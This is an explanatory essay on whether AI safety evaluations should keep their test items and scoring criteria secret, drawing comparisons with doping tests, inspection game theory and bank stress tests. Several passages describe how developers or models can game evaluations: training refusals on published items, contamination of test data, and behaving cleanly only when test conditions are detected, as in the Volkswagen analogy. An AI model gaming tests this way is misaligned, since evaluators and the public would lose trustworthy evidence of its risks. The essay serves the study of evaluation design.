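# Should the criteria behind AI safety evaluations be kept secret from those being tested?

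## What can be kept secret in a test, and from whom

An AI safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors run these evaluations on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Companies and regulators use the results to decide whether a model is fit for release. How much of the test the tested party should know beforehand is an open question. Drug testing in sport raises a similar question, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which writes the rules, publishes some parts of the test and keeps others secret.

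In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Yarin Gal (2024) imagines a competition for AI systems that give cooking instructions. The organiser releases a set of kitchen-safety questions, such as whether to take french fries out of boiling oil with your fingers, along with the answers. The entrants make sure their systems get those questions right. If the organiser then tests on the same questions, every system shows zero risk, but the results don't show how any of them would handle other hazards, such as a hot oven tray. So the organiser writes new questions and keeps them secret from the entrants.

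Suppose an entrant's system fails the hidden test, with 12 of its 100 answers marked unsafe. It may have told people to reach into the oil, or it may have recommended a fork when the answer key accepted only tongs. The entrant sees only the score, so it cannot tell whether the system is dangerous or the answer key is wrong, and it has no grounds to appeal.

### From a threat to a verdict

Evaluations of frontier models follow the same pattern with higher stakes. An evaluator starts from a threat, such as a model helping an unskilled person break into a company's network. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to state which user they have in mind. A typical user asks once, but a criminal may ask the same thing in hundreds of ways, which calls for a different test.

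The evaluator then turns the threat into tasks, such as questions with known answers or a practice network for the model to attack. A program, a second language model, or a person with a written rubric scores the responses. Each can make different mistakes. A language model that counts refusals, for example, may misread the same kind of answer every time, so ISED wants evaluators to include human spot checks and report how many they did.

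The score is an estimate. In ISED's example, a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, the range of scores expected from similar sets of questions. The verdict comes from comparing the score with a pass mark. If the pass mark were 80%, a score of 83% would leave considerable doubt about whether the model's true success rate was above it.

Choosing what to count is harder than it looks. Gal helped run a competition in which AI systems marked tumours on brain scans and flagged where they were unsure. An obvious first metric would penalise a system for calling healthy tissue a tumour, but a system that always answered "no tumour" would then score perfectly. The organisers closed this and other loopholes before launch, but the entrants found new ones, so the organisers revised the metric for the following year.

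A red team looks for the inputs that make a system behave worst, because a malicious user will look for them too. Write r(p) for the share of safety questions that the system answers unsafely when the user puts the prompt p before them. The risk from a determined attacker is the largest r(p) over every prompt that anyone could write. A red team can try only some of those prompts, so the worst value it finds is, sampling error aside, a lower bound on the true risk. Gal illustrates this with two kitchen questions, one about a deep fryer and one about an oven. Telling the system "I have no utensils" makes it answer the fryer question unsafely, which gives a risk score of 0.5. Adding that there are no gloves either raises the score to 1.0, because the red team has tried harder, not because the system has changed.

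A careful red team uses one set of questions to choose its most damaging prompt and another to measure the damage. It could raise the measured damage by tuning the prompt on the test questions, but the result would be weak evidence about real use. For that reason, Gal wants the people who design the metric to be different from those who attack the system.

### Six layers and several audiences

Each step gives the evaluator something to hide, so "a secret test" can mean quite different things.

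| Layer | In an AI evaluation | In a doping test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The capability or behaviour that counts as dangerous | The list of banned substances and methods |
| Method | The type of test, and the tools and help the model gets | The assay, the laboratory procedure that detects a substance |
| Test items | The exact prompts, tasks or scenarios | The substances the laboratory looks for in this sample |
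| Scoring criteria | The rubric and the pass mark | The decision limit, the measured value above which the laboratory reports a positive |
| Timing and selection | When the test happens, and on which version of the model | Which athlete gives a sample, where and when |
| Results | Scores, transcripts and weaknesses found | The laboratory's finding and its data |

Keeping one layer of a test secret does not help if the weakness is in another layer. Gal recalls the Volkswagen case of 2015, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company's cars switched to a cleaner mode under laboratory conditions. On the road they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the American limit. Keeping the limit secret would not have helped, because the cars ran as cleanly as they could whenever they detected test conditions.

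An evaluator can share details of a test with some groups and withhold them from others. ISED distinguishes the public from trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, and from the developers, who may need to know exactly which weaknesses the evaluator found to fix them. Anything published to the public is also available to malicious users. Secrecy between rival developers matters too, because a company may be willing to show a weakness to a government institute but not to a competitor, and a ranking means little if one entrant has seen the questions.

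Keeping a test secret from the developer is also different from keeping it secret from the model. A developer's staff can know the questions and still keep them out of the training data, and a model can learn test questions from text gathered from the web without anyone at the company having looked at them. Keeping questions from the developer is hard because a company that runs the model on its own servers can record every prompt, unless a contract or technical arrangement prevents it.

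Even a score alone reveals something about a hidden test. Competition entrants can fit their systems to the hidden questions knowing only whether each attempt scored better than the last. As Gal describes, organisers therefore often keep two hidden sets of questions, one for the public ranking and another for the real measurement.

### What athletes know and when they know it

Anti-doping treats the layers differently. Under the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) must publish its list of banned substances and methods, the Prohibited List, at least once a year (Article 4.1), after sending the proposed content to governments and sports bodies for comment. The list normally takes effect three months after publication. WADA published the 2026 list on 24 September 2025, and it applied from 1 January 2026, according to *The 2026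 Prohibited List* (2025), a notice from the British anti-doping agency, UKAD. The 2027 list is already public.

A published rule may not name everything it covers, and the List bans some drugs by category. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List* explains to track and field athletes that an unlisted drug can still be banned if its chemical structure or biological effect is similar to that of a listed one, or if no regulator has approved it for human use. Although the List is public, the Code doesn't allow athletes to challenge WADA's decision to put a substance on it.

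Testing methods are less public. WADA publishes its mandatory technical documents, including decision limits. But WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) also provides for Technical Notes, which give laboratories confidential, detailed guidance on particular methods. A laboratory may show a printed copy to the bodies that accredit it. Laboratories may also use their own methods in addition to the compulsory ones and, at their own expense, look for banned substances outside the standard menu. An athlete can therefore know that a drug is banned without knowing that a laboratory has learned to detect it.

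Two protections limit this. First, a laboratory must validate a method before using it on athletes' samples. If the method is not yet within the laboratory's formal accreditation, then under WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* the laboratory may be required to produce the validation records to support a positive result. Second, when WADA lowers a decision limit, which is the test's pass mark, laboratories may not apply the new limit to samples collected before it took effect. They apply a raised limit, which helps the athlete, as soon as WADA has approved and published it.

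Suppose a cyclist is selected to give a urine sample during a training week. Under WADA's *2027 International Standard for Testing*, only those who strictly need to know may learn of her selection in advance, and with few exceptions she is the first person the officer notifies. The officer tells her under whose authority the test takes place and what her rights are, including the right to have a representative with her. From then on somebody keeps her in view, and the sample must be the first urine she passes. It goes into two numbered bottles, A and B, with seals that show any tampering. The bottles do not carry her name, so the laboratory's analysts cannot tell from them whose urine they are testing.

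The laboratory screens part of the A sample. If the screen suggests a banned substance, the analysts take a fresh portion from the same bottle and run a confirmation test at least as selective as the first, usually with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. For a substance with no decision limit, any reported quantity is a violation. For one with a limit, the laboratory normally averages three measurements. A result above the limit means, with at least 95% confidence, that the true level exceeds the permitted threshold.

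The laboratory then reports an "adverse analytical finding" to the organisation responsible for the case, which notifies the cyclist and must usually suspend her provisionally, unless the drug is a kind that athletes are more likely to take for reasons other than performance. She can ask for the B sample to be analysed, normally by the same laboratory. She may watch it being opened with up to two representatives, and an independent witness attends if she doesn't. She can also request the analytical data and the laboratory's interpretation of them. If the B sample does not confirm the finding, the result counts as negative and any suspension based on it ends. If it does, or if she waives the second analysis, the organisation has enough proof to charge her, regardless of her intent. She can then contest the charge at a hearing, where the panel starts by presuming that WADA-approved methods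 are scientifically valid.

The cyclist is surprised by the test but is told a good deal about it afterward. The developer who failed on hidden kitchen questions was also surprised, but was not given that information afterward.

### The reasons on each side

The oldest argument for secrecy is that a tested party that knows what earns a pass can work towards that and ignore what the test was meant to measure. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Audit Cards* that companies under audit, in AI and elsewhere, have strong incentives to do this and to influence how the auditor reports the outcome. Gal's first principle is to assume that every evaluation has an adversary. WADA similarly cites surprise and deterrence as reasons for testing athletes unannounced.

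Contamination can happen without anyone trying to cheat. Once an evaluator publishes test questions, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then reproduce the answers without having the ability being tested. Evaluators sometimes plant "canary strings", distinctive pieces of text that help to detect contamination, but ISED considers it generally difficult to keep public material out of training data. It wants evaluators to withhold part of each benchmark. Developers can generate imitation questions from the public part, so evaluators must withhold a large proportion to reduce the risk substantially, and they still disagree about how large. A test question may be worthless once a model has trained on it, a problem with no exact counterpart in doping, where an assay still works on a frozen sample after athletes have heard of it.

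Evaluations can also contain dangerous information. A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon may need detailed questions and correct answers about making one. A full account of a successful jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, shows readers how to repeat it. ISED's alternative to full disclosure is to describe how the evaluator built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples, and to share the sensitive parts only with vetted recipients.

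The first reason for publication is fair notice. The Code holds athletes responsible for knowing what is on the List, which would be hard to defend if they could not read it. UKAD says athletes use the months before a new edition applies to check their medicines and, where necessary, apply for a medical exemption. A developer has the same interest in learning which capabilities count as dangerous while it can still build safeguards against them.

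Publication also lets other people check whether the metric measures what the evaluator says it does and whether the test conditions resemble real use. Researchers who can see the questions and the rubric can find faults such as the answer key that accepts only tongs. In the brain-scan competition, entrants who were trying to win exposed many of the flaws.

The last reason is public trust. Most people affected by a verdict will never run the test, so they have to judge the verdict from what the evaluator reports, including who did the work and who paid. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluator tested and 1.15 on how. They scored lower on details that no model could use to cheat, averaging 0.35 on the auditors' access and resources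 and 0.15 on how the auditors were chosen and paid.

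## What economic and game theory predict about hidden tests

Economists call this kind of choice an inspection problem. An inspector can check only part of what matters, and the inspected party decides how much to fix based on where it expects the inspector to look. Whether the inspector should keep its plans secret depends largely on how serious a failure would be.

### Ten hazard areas and three tests

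Suppose a model could be dangerous in ten areas, such as breaking into networks or giving advice on poisons, and the auditor has time to test three. Making the model safe in an area costs the developer 1, and failing the test in an area costs it P, which covers fines, delay and lost sales. The test catches every unfixed area and passes every fixed one, and the developer cares only about its total expected cost.

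If the auditor announces the three areas but hides the test items, the developer can pass only by fixing those areas. It fixes all three whenever P is greater than 1. It ignores the other seven because the auditor won't test them.

If the auditor instead draws the three areas at random and tells nobody, each area has a 30% chance of being tested, so leaving it unfixed costs 0.3P on average. The developer fixes all ten areas if 0.3P is greater than 1, or P is above about 3.33, and otherwise fixes none. At P = 5, the expected penalty is 1.5 per unfixed area, so secrecy produces ten fixes instead of three. At P = 2, the expected penalty is only 0.6 per unfixed area, so the developer fixes nothing and accepts an expected loss of 6 rather than spending 10 on fixes.

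Publishing the exact test items is worse than either. The developer can train the model to refuse those particular questions. If this patch costs 0.2 per area, the developer spends 0.6 and passes all three tests without fixing the underlying problems. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the developer never pays it.

Secrets can also leak. At P = 5, suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer learns the three areas before it starts work. It fixes three areas if it learns them and ten if it doesn't, an average of 6.5. That is still better than announcing the areas, which gets only three fixed. But if the leak also includes the test items, a developer that learns them fixes nothing, and the average falls to 5. If the chance of such a leak is above 70%, the auditor would do better to announce the areas and keep only the items secret.

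The auditor can also reveal part of its plan. At P = 2, it could name five areas and say that it will test three of them. Each area then has a 60% chance of being tested and an expected penalty of 1.2 if left unfixed, so the developer fixes all five. A developer that fixes nothing expects to pay 3P in total, however many areas the auditor names. Naming more areas divides that total further, so fixing them all is worthwhile only if the auditor names fewer than 3P.

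| What the developer knows beforehand | Areas fixed at P = 2 | Areas fixed at P = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The three areas, but not the items | 3 | 3 |
| Five areas, of which the auditor will test three | 5 | 5 |
| Only that the auditor will draw three of the ten | 0 | 10 |
| The three areas, with probability one half | 1.5 on average | 6.5 on average |
| The exact items | 0 | 0 |

Suppose instead that the test is faulty, catching only 80% of unfixed areas and wrongly failing 20% of fixed ones. Fixing an area then lowers its chance of failing a test from 80% to 20%. With secret areas and P = 5, each fix saves the developer an expected 0.3 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is less than the fix costs, so the developer fixes nothing. With announced areas, each fix saves 3, and the developer still fixes three. A secret draw therefore needs a more accurate test or a higher penalty than an announced one to motivate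 fixes.

### Costs and attitudes to risk

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, reached a similar result for school exams using a model of speeding drivers. Police who can watch only part of a road can either announce where they will be, so that drivers slow down there, or keep the location secret and hope that drivers slow down everywhere. Lazear concluded that the best rules for an exam depend on how hard it is to learn the material and to monitor learning. Pupils who find learning hard need concentrated incentives, so the school should tell them exactly what the exam requires. A vaguer standard works better for more able pupils.

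The same is true of developers in the ten-area example. At P = 2, a developer whose fixes cost 0.5 instead of 1 would fix all ten areas under secrecy, because the expected penalty of 0.6 is higher than the cost. An auditor that sets one penalty for everyone might therefore get more fixes from a well-staffed company by hiding which areas it will test, and more from a struggling one by announcing them.

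Naming five areas also resembles a policing strategy. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) showed in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that police who want to minimise crime may do best with random crackdowns, which are intermittent periods of especially heavy surveillance, because the same officers might deter hardly anyone if they were spread thinly and evenly.

So far the developer has been indifferent to risk, and secrecy has worked only through the size of the penalty. Secrecy can also work on people who dislike uncertainty. The idea goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the exam would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this holds. They consider a worker with two tasks, one of which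 he finds easier. Only he knows which, and his employer needs a reasonable amount of both.

If the worker knows the pay rates, he puts too much effort into the easier task. Ederer and colleagues consider only contracts in which pay rises linearly with measured performance. They prove that no announced contract of this kind, or menu of such contracts, can make both kinds of worker put effort into both tasks. They propose instead that the employer commit to two pay schedules, choose between them at random, and tell the worker which one applies only after he has done the work.

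Suppose one schedule pays 3 per unit of effort on the first task and 1 per unit on the second, and the other schedule reverses the rates. A worker who puts all ten units of his effort into the first task earns either 30 or 10. If he splits his effort evenly, he earns 20 under either schedule. The average is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk has a reason to split.

The employer has to compensate the worker for the worry that opacity causes. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract is better than an opaque one if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, if he minds risk too little to balance his effort across them, or if the employer doesn't need much balance. Opacity is most attractive when the worker only slightly prefers one task and the employer can measure performance precisely.

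A developer probably knows better than an auditor which hazards are easy to fix. Balancing safety work across hazards matters, since a model that is safe in nine areas can still do great harm in the tenth. The developer's attitude to risk is harder to judge. A company with one big launch at stake may work hard to avoid an unpredictable failure, while one that can submit a new version next month may not.

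Published criteria do get gamed. Ederer and colleagues cite American law schools, which knew the weights in the *U.S. News* ranking. Some cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test scores, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. These cases are good evidence of a problem with known weights, but we can't learn from them how the schools would have behaved if the weights had been hidden.

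### When hiding the rule makes decisions worse

A tested party that doesn't know the rule may prepare more broadly, but it may also prepare in the wrong way. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that uses a formula to approve or refuse loans. Applicants can change some of their details, for example by opening more credit cards, without becoming more likely to repay. A bank that expects this sets a higher threshold for approval so that unqualified applicants can't easily reach it, which means qualified applicants also have to improve their details a little.

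If a bank publishes its formula for approving loans, applicants know how much they need to change to qualify. If it doesn't, they have to guess from whether their friends got loans. Some stop just short of qualifying, some change the wrong thing, and others wrongly conclude that it isn't worth trying.

Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate with a secret formula minus its error rate with the same formula made public. A positive price means secrecy has hurt the bank. They show that the price must be positive if D, the share of applicants whose verdict changes because of secrecy, is more than twice e, the error rate under the public formula. Secrecy can correct the verdicts of at most a share e of applicants, because the public formula was wrong about only that many. The remaining changes, at least D − e, turn right verdicts into wrong ones, so the error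 rate rises by at least D − 2e. If the public formula is wrong about 5% of applicants, secrecy must make the decisions worse once it changes more than 10% of verdicts.

The only people whose verdict changes are those the bank would have approved under the public formula and now refuses.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online marketplace for loans between individuals. They simulated applicants who learned the formula from a limited number of earlier decisions. Secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. Roughly half of the qualified applicants with little information were denied a loan they would have got without secrecy. "Qualified" here meant having a good risk score from Prosper, so the experiment doesn't measure who would have repaid.

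One simulated applicant would have got a loan on her true details. The bank had refused all but one of the people she could learn from, so she misjudged its lending formula, changed her details and was refused.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing that the price of opacity can be positive when applicants adapt. They also found cases in which secrecy helped the bank. Their warning applies to a bank that designs its formula for fully informed applicants and then keeps them uninformed. A bank that could predict the applicants' wrong guesses could adjust its formula for them, but they consider that unrealistic.

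An AI developer could make a similar mistake if the auditor hid the scoring criteria. If the developer guessed that the auditor counts any answer about chemistry as dangerous, it might train its model to refuse harmless homework questions. Hiding only the test items carries less of this risk, because the developer still knows what counts as a safe answer.

### Random tests for AI developers

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI developers. In its model, society cares about many tasks, each weighted by how much it matters in real use. The auditor knows only some of them. The developer may know others, perhaps from its own private tests, but it doesn't know which tasks the auditor has. It builds the AI model it expects to score best. Truong and colleagues leave contamination aside, so a better score on a task means real improvement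 at it.

An auditor that publishes a fixed set of tasks gives the developer no reason to do well on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that if the auditor's knowledge is incomplete, no published set can guarantee the best result for society, because some missing task could always make the developer's best-scoring model a poor choice. They suggest that the auditor keep its tasks hidden, draw one at random and score the model on that. The developer then prepares for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is to come up.

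Secrecy can therefore produce improvements in areas the auditor has never thought of. Suppose that in the ten-area example the auditor has tests for only six areas. A developer that believes all ten are in the draw still fixes all ten at P = 5, but it fixes the other four only because it overestimates the auditor.

Truong and colleagues put a limit on what society loses if the developer's beliefs are wrong. They define regret as the gap between the best model the developer could have built for society and the one it actually builds, and prove that

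regret ≤ 4B × TV.

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs are from the true weights. It is half the sum of the absolute differences over all tasks. If ten tasks matter equally, each has a weight of 0.1. A developer that thinks only eight of them can come up gives each of those 0.125 and the other two zero. TV is then half of (8 × 0.025 + 2 × 0.1), or 0.2. With B = 1, regret is at most 0.8.

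That limit is loose. Regret can never exceed B, so the formula is informative only when TV is below a quarter. But when the developer's beliefs are exactly right, TV is zero and the developer builds the best model for society.

A score on one random task is too noisy to rank models or decide on a release. Testing k tasks divides the variance of the score by roughly k when the auditor has many more to draw from, so nine tasks cut the typical error to about a third. But when the auditor reveals the tasks after each round, the developer learns what the auditor tends to test and can specialise. Truong and colleagues consider a developer that starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and updates them after every round. They prove that regret after t rounds of k tasks each is at most 4B × kt/(kt + N), where N is the total number of tasks that matter. With N = 400 and B = 1, this bound is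 about 0.10 for ten rounds of one task and about 0.36 for ten rounds of four tasks. These are upper bounds, and leakage may do far less damage in practice.

The auditor can fight back by looking for gaps in its own tests, for instance through users' reports of failures that no test predicted. Let ρ be the share of its testing that it moves toward newly found gaps in each round, and σ the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. Truong and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for the number of tasks to use per round:

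k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ).

For N = 400 and σ = 0.5, this gives between three and four tasks when ρ is 0.1, and nearly five when ρ is 0.2. An auditor that updates its tests faster can reveal more of them.

Truong and colleagues ran simulations based on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They used 48 AI systems' answers to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each question relied on them. They then simulated a developer with fixed capacity, who could improve one skill only by weakening another. The simulations included 400 tasks, but the auditor could use only 90 of them because it knew about four of the eight skills.

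When the auditor published its tasks, the developer trained for the four visible skills, and publishing more tasks didn't solve the problem. When the auditor drew hidden tasks at random, a developer that knew about most of the skills and had enough tasks to practise on came close to the best result for society. A developer that knew about only a few skills did much worse because it couldn't prepare for the others.

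In simulations of 200 rounds, regret kept growing if the auditor never updated its tests, and grew faster if it revealed more tasks per round. With ρ at 0.1 or 0.2, regret rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and rarely updating them. Truong and colleagues say this is the default for many benchmarks.

The tasks are realistic because they come from MMLU-Pro data, but the developer is simulated and designed to respond rationally, so the experiment doesn't show whether real companies would respond to hidden tests by preparing broadly. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that developers' beliefs are hard to measure and that private tests can reduce public accountability. Updating the tests quickly may also be difficult. HELM, a well-known collection of language-model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds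 a year.

### Bank stress tests

Banking regulators have had to make this choice. Every year the US Federal Reserve estimates how much capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. The recession scenario corresponds to a test item, and the models that predict losses from a bank's portfolio correspond to the scoring criteria.

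For years the Fed described its models only in broad terms. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system", because banks would move into risks the models measure poorly. Banks complained that they could prepare as well as possible and still face an unexpected, costly failure.

Leitner and Williams (2020) model both problems in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. A bank chooses between a safe asset that always pays $1 and a risky one that pays $2 in normal times but only x dollars, less than $1, in a crisis. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 20%, and the bank's losses on the risky asset would then cost the rest of the economy $3.50. The bank expects to earn 0.6 + 0.2x dollars more from the risky asset than from the safe one, so it always prefers the risky asset. The expected cost to the rest of the economy is $0.70, so society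 as a whole gains only if x is more than 0.5. The bank knows x, but the regulator has only a rough estimate from its model.

If the regulator reveals a passing estimate in advance, the bank buys the risky asset even when it knows x is only 0.1. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to worry that a bad asset will fail the test, but it may also avoid a good one. Suppose x is 0.55, which makes the asset worth 0.71 to the bank, and failing the test would cost it 2. With a 70% chance of passing, the bank expects to gain 0.50 and lose 0.60, so it keeps the safe asset. If the regulator lowers the pass mark enough to raise that chance to 75%, the expected gain is 0.53 and the expected loss is 0.50, so the bank invests.

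This is why Leitner and Williams find that full secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can freely adjust the pass mark. The regulator can then use secrecy to prevent gaming and an easier test to prevent excessive caution. But full disclosure is better when banks differ enough from one another and the regulator must apply the same pass mark to all of them. Partial disclosure can also be better than full secrecy, for example when banks have a high appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls aren't very costly, according to the version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Leitner and Williams, 2023).

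These results assume that the regulator commits to its pass mark and disclosure policy before the bank invests, and that the bank knows more about its risks than the regulator does. The second assumption fits AI developers fairly well. But developers differ widely in size and in what their models can do, so a single secret pass mark for all of them could run into the problem that favours disclosure for banks.

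The Fed has moved steadily toward openness. In 2019 it began to publish more about certain equations and to show how its models treat hypothetical loan portfolios. It acknowledged that more detail would make the test more credible, but it had also heard warnings that banks could use the detail to reverse-engineer the test. It announced a much bigger change in December 2024, in the press release *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework* (2024). Banking groups sued the Fed that month, and Hintze (2026) reports that their complaint about opaque models and volatile results spurred the reform.

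In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress test models and invite comments on them. In her *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said this would cover all the models that determine a bank's hypothetical losses and revenues. The Board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The public can now comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's last two results to set capital requirements. It expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in those requirements without materially changing their overall level, according to 鲍 (2026) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.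 Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and make banks less resilient.

The Fed's decision is weak evidence that gaming is harmless, because legal pressure strongly influenced it. The June 2026 test results are also inconclusive. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the big banks' total capital fell in that test by the smallest amount since the Fed reformed it in 2020. Banks had seen the proposed models and scenarios months earlier, so gaming is one possible explanation, but a milder scenario or stronger banks could have produced the same result. Banks also had less reason than usual to game this test, because the Federal Reserve (2026) had already decided in February to leave the capital requirements unchanged until 2027.

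## Unannounced doping tests and how athletes adapted

Anti-doping laboratories have occasionally had a working test for a drug that its users thought was undetectable. Athletes knew that steroids and blood boosters were banned, but the laboratories kept the test secret for a few weeks or months. Two cases are documented in detail, one in American athletics in 2003 and the other at the Tour de France in 2008.

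### A syringe in the post

On 5 June 2003 an anonymous caller told the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) that athletes were using an undetectable steroid. He named the supplier as Victor Conte, who ran the Bay Area Laboratory Co-Operative (BALCO), a nutrition company near San Francisco. A syringe containing an unknown clear liquid arrived the next day, according to USADA's chronology. The caller was a track coach, whom Fox News' *Scientists Uncover Detection-Proof Steroid* later identified as Trevor Graham.

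USADA sent some of the liquid to Don Catlin, who ran the Olympic drug-testing laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). His team first ran the standard test for steroids, in which a gas chromatograph separates the compounds in a sample and a mass spectrometer breaks each one into fragments whose pattern identifies it. A steroid normally shows up as one sharp peak, but this one broke down in the machine and left 25 or 30 small peaks. A laboratory screening an athlete's urine would therefore have seen nothing that looked like a steroid.

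The chemists found a way to stabilise the molecule, then worked out a likely structure from its fragments. *Decoding a Steroid* (Longman and Drape, 2003) reports that they had drawn the structure by 1 July. Two days later they had made some of the compound, and it matched the liquid from the syringe. It resembled gestrinone, a treatment for gynaecological problems, and trenbolone, which ranchers give to cattle. Catlin's team called it tetrahydrogestrinone, or THG, and found no sign in a worldwide database that anyone had made it or written about it before.

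Once the team knew the molecule, they still had to find out how it would appear in urine. They couldn't ethically give THG to a person, so a primate centre gave it to a baboon, whose urine showed the drug throughout the three or four days of collection. USADA also asked an Australian laboratory to make THG as a reference material, and a chemistry professor at the University of Minnesota to verify the structure. Outside experts had therefore checked the chemistry behind the new test while the athletes still knew nothing about it.

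### What three months of secrecy achieved

Catlin believed that if word got out, athletes would stop taking THG before he had a test for it. He shared details only with the staff who needed them, and most of his employees learned about the drug from the news.

The US championships opened in Palo Alto on 19 June, the same week the laboratory first detected the unknown steroid. Athletes on THG competed there and passed the ordinary drug test. In September, Catlin's laboratory ran the new test on 550 refrigerated urine samples from the championships, from tests outside competition, and from the IAAF, the world governing body of athletics. Some samples that had passed the ordinary test failed the new one, according to Daily Bruin's *Head of UCLA lab discovers previously untraceable steroid* (2003). On 23 September, UCLA reported that five athletes had tested positive for THG, and in mid-October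 USADA announced the discovery.

One of the five was the British sprinter Dwain Chambers. He gave the sample that tested positive at a training session in Germany on 1 August, according to Eurosport's *Positive A sample* (2003). By then Catlin's team had known the structure of THG for about four weeks. If the news had leaked in early July, Chambers would have had time to stop, so he may well have been caught only because the discovery was kept secret.

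The delay let athletes on THG keep competing against clean rivals all summer. Similarly, an auditor who found a dangerous capability in an AI model and kept quiet while refining the test would leave the public exposed to it.

All five athletes served or agreed to bans. Chambers, John McEwen, Melissa Price and Kevin Toth got two years each, and Regina Jacobs got four. In its chronology, USADA also lists five athletes it sanctioned over BALCO without a positive test for THG: Kelli White, Alvin Harrison, Michelle Collins, Chryste Gaines and Tim Montgomery. The panel in Collins's case found that she had used THG and other drugs and had evaded the tests of the time. Half of these ten cases therefore came from the hidden test and the rest from other evidence.

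Laboratories elsewhere found little THG. The IAAF rechecked samples from 402 athletes at the August world championships in Paris and found two positives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Positive Tests for THG*. The French newspaper *L'Équipe* identified them as Chambers and Toth, whom testers had already caught through other samples. Rowing's federation re-analysed every sample from its 2003 championships and found no THG, according to World Rowing's *A clean start to 2004* (2011). Perhaps only a small circle around BALCO used THG, but other athletes may have been using other drugs, which the new test could not detect.

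### CERA at the 2008 Tour de France

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen to the muscles. Kidney patients take a manufactured version for anaemia, and endurance athletes have misused it for decades. CERA is a longer-lasting form, sold by the Swiss company Roche as Mircera. Velo's *Riccardo Riccò tests positive; Saunier Duval team withdraws from Tour de France* reports that by the summer of 2008 cyclists were hearing rumours that some riders had a new, undetectable drug, which many took to be Mircera.

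In fact, WADA had been preparing for CERA. Roche had cooperated with the agency since 2004 and had given it samples of the drug and chemicals for testing, according to BikeRadar's *Tour update*. The existing urine test for EPO could tell CERA from the natural hormone, but nobody had announced this.

The Italian cyclist Riccardo Riccò gave a urine sample after the stage 4 time trial, then won stages 6 and 9. About an hour before stage 12, he learned that the sample had tested positive. Police took him away for questioning, and his team withdrew from the race.

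Little CERA passes into urine, which makes the drug hard to detect there. Of four urine samples that Riccò gave over 11 days, two were clearly positive, one contained traces and one contained none. Urine from Stefan Schumacher, Bernhard Kohl and Riccò's teammate Leonardo Piepoli showed only faint signs of the drug. The laboratory then analysed blood samples that the four men had given before and during the race, and all eight contained CERA.

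The testers' advantage came from early access to the drug. A different account soon spread, in which Roche had put a secret molecule into the drug so that laboratories could trace it. WADA's president, John Fahey, seemed to say this to an Australian interviewer. WADA's spokesman and Roche both said that the company had added no marker, and the spokesman said that people may have misinterpreted Fahey. The confusion may have come from the word "pegylated", which describes how the drug's makers attach a stabilising molecule, polyethylene glycol, to the hormone.

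Officials presented the case as proof that they were ahead of the cheats. In *CERA's shadow casts doubt*, Stokes (2008) objected that CERA had been on sale in Europe, as Mircera, since the summer of 2007, almost a year before Riccò's positive test. Riders could have used it in the 2007 Tour of Spain and world championships, or in the 2008 Giro d'Italia. Riccò finished second in that Giro and Emanuele Sella won its climbing prize, and both later tested positive for CERA. Kohl said he had first heard of the drug in 2007. By December 2008, nobody had tested any sample from before the summer of 2008 for CERA. According to Pat McQuaid, the president of cycling's world federation (UCI), WADA required laboratories to keep urine for only three months.

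Jonathan Vaughters, who managed a rival team, was more impressed. He compared the case to having a test for the original EPO in 1990. Laboratories had no urine test for that drug until 2000, so a delay of about a year was short by comparison. Stokes's criticism is still fair, because WADA had the newer molecule well before riders could buy it. The first known catch came nearly a year after it went on sale.

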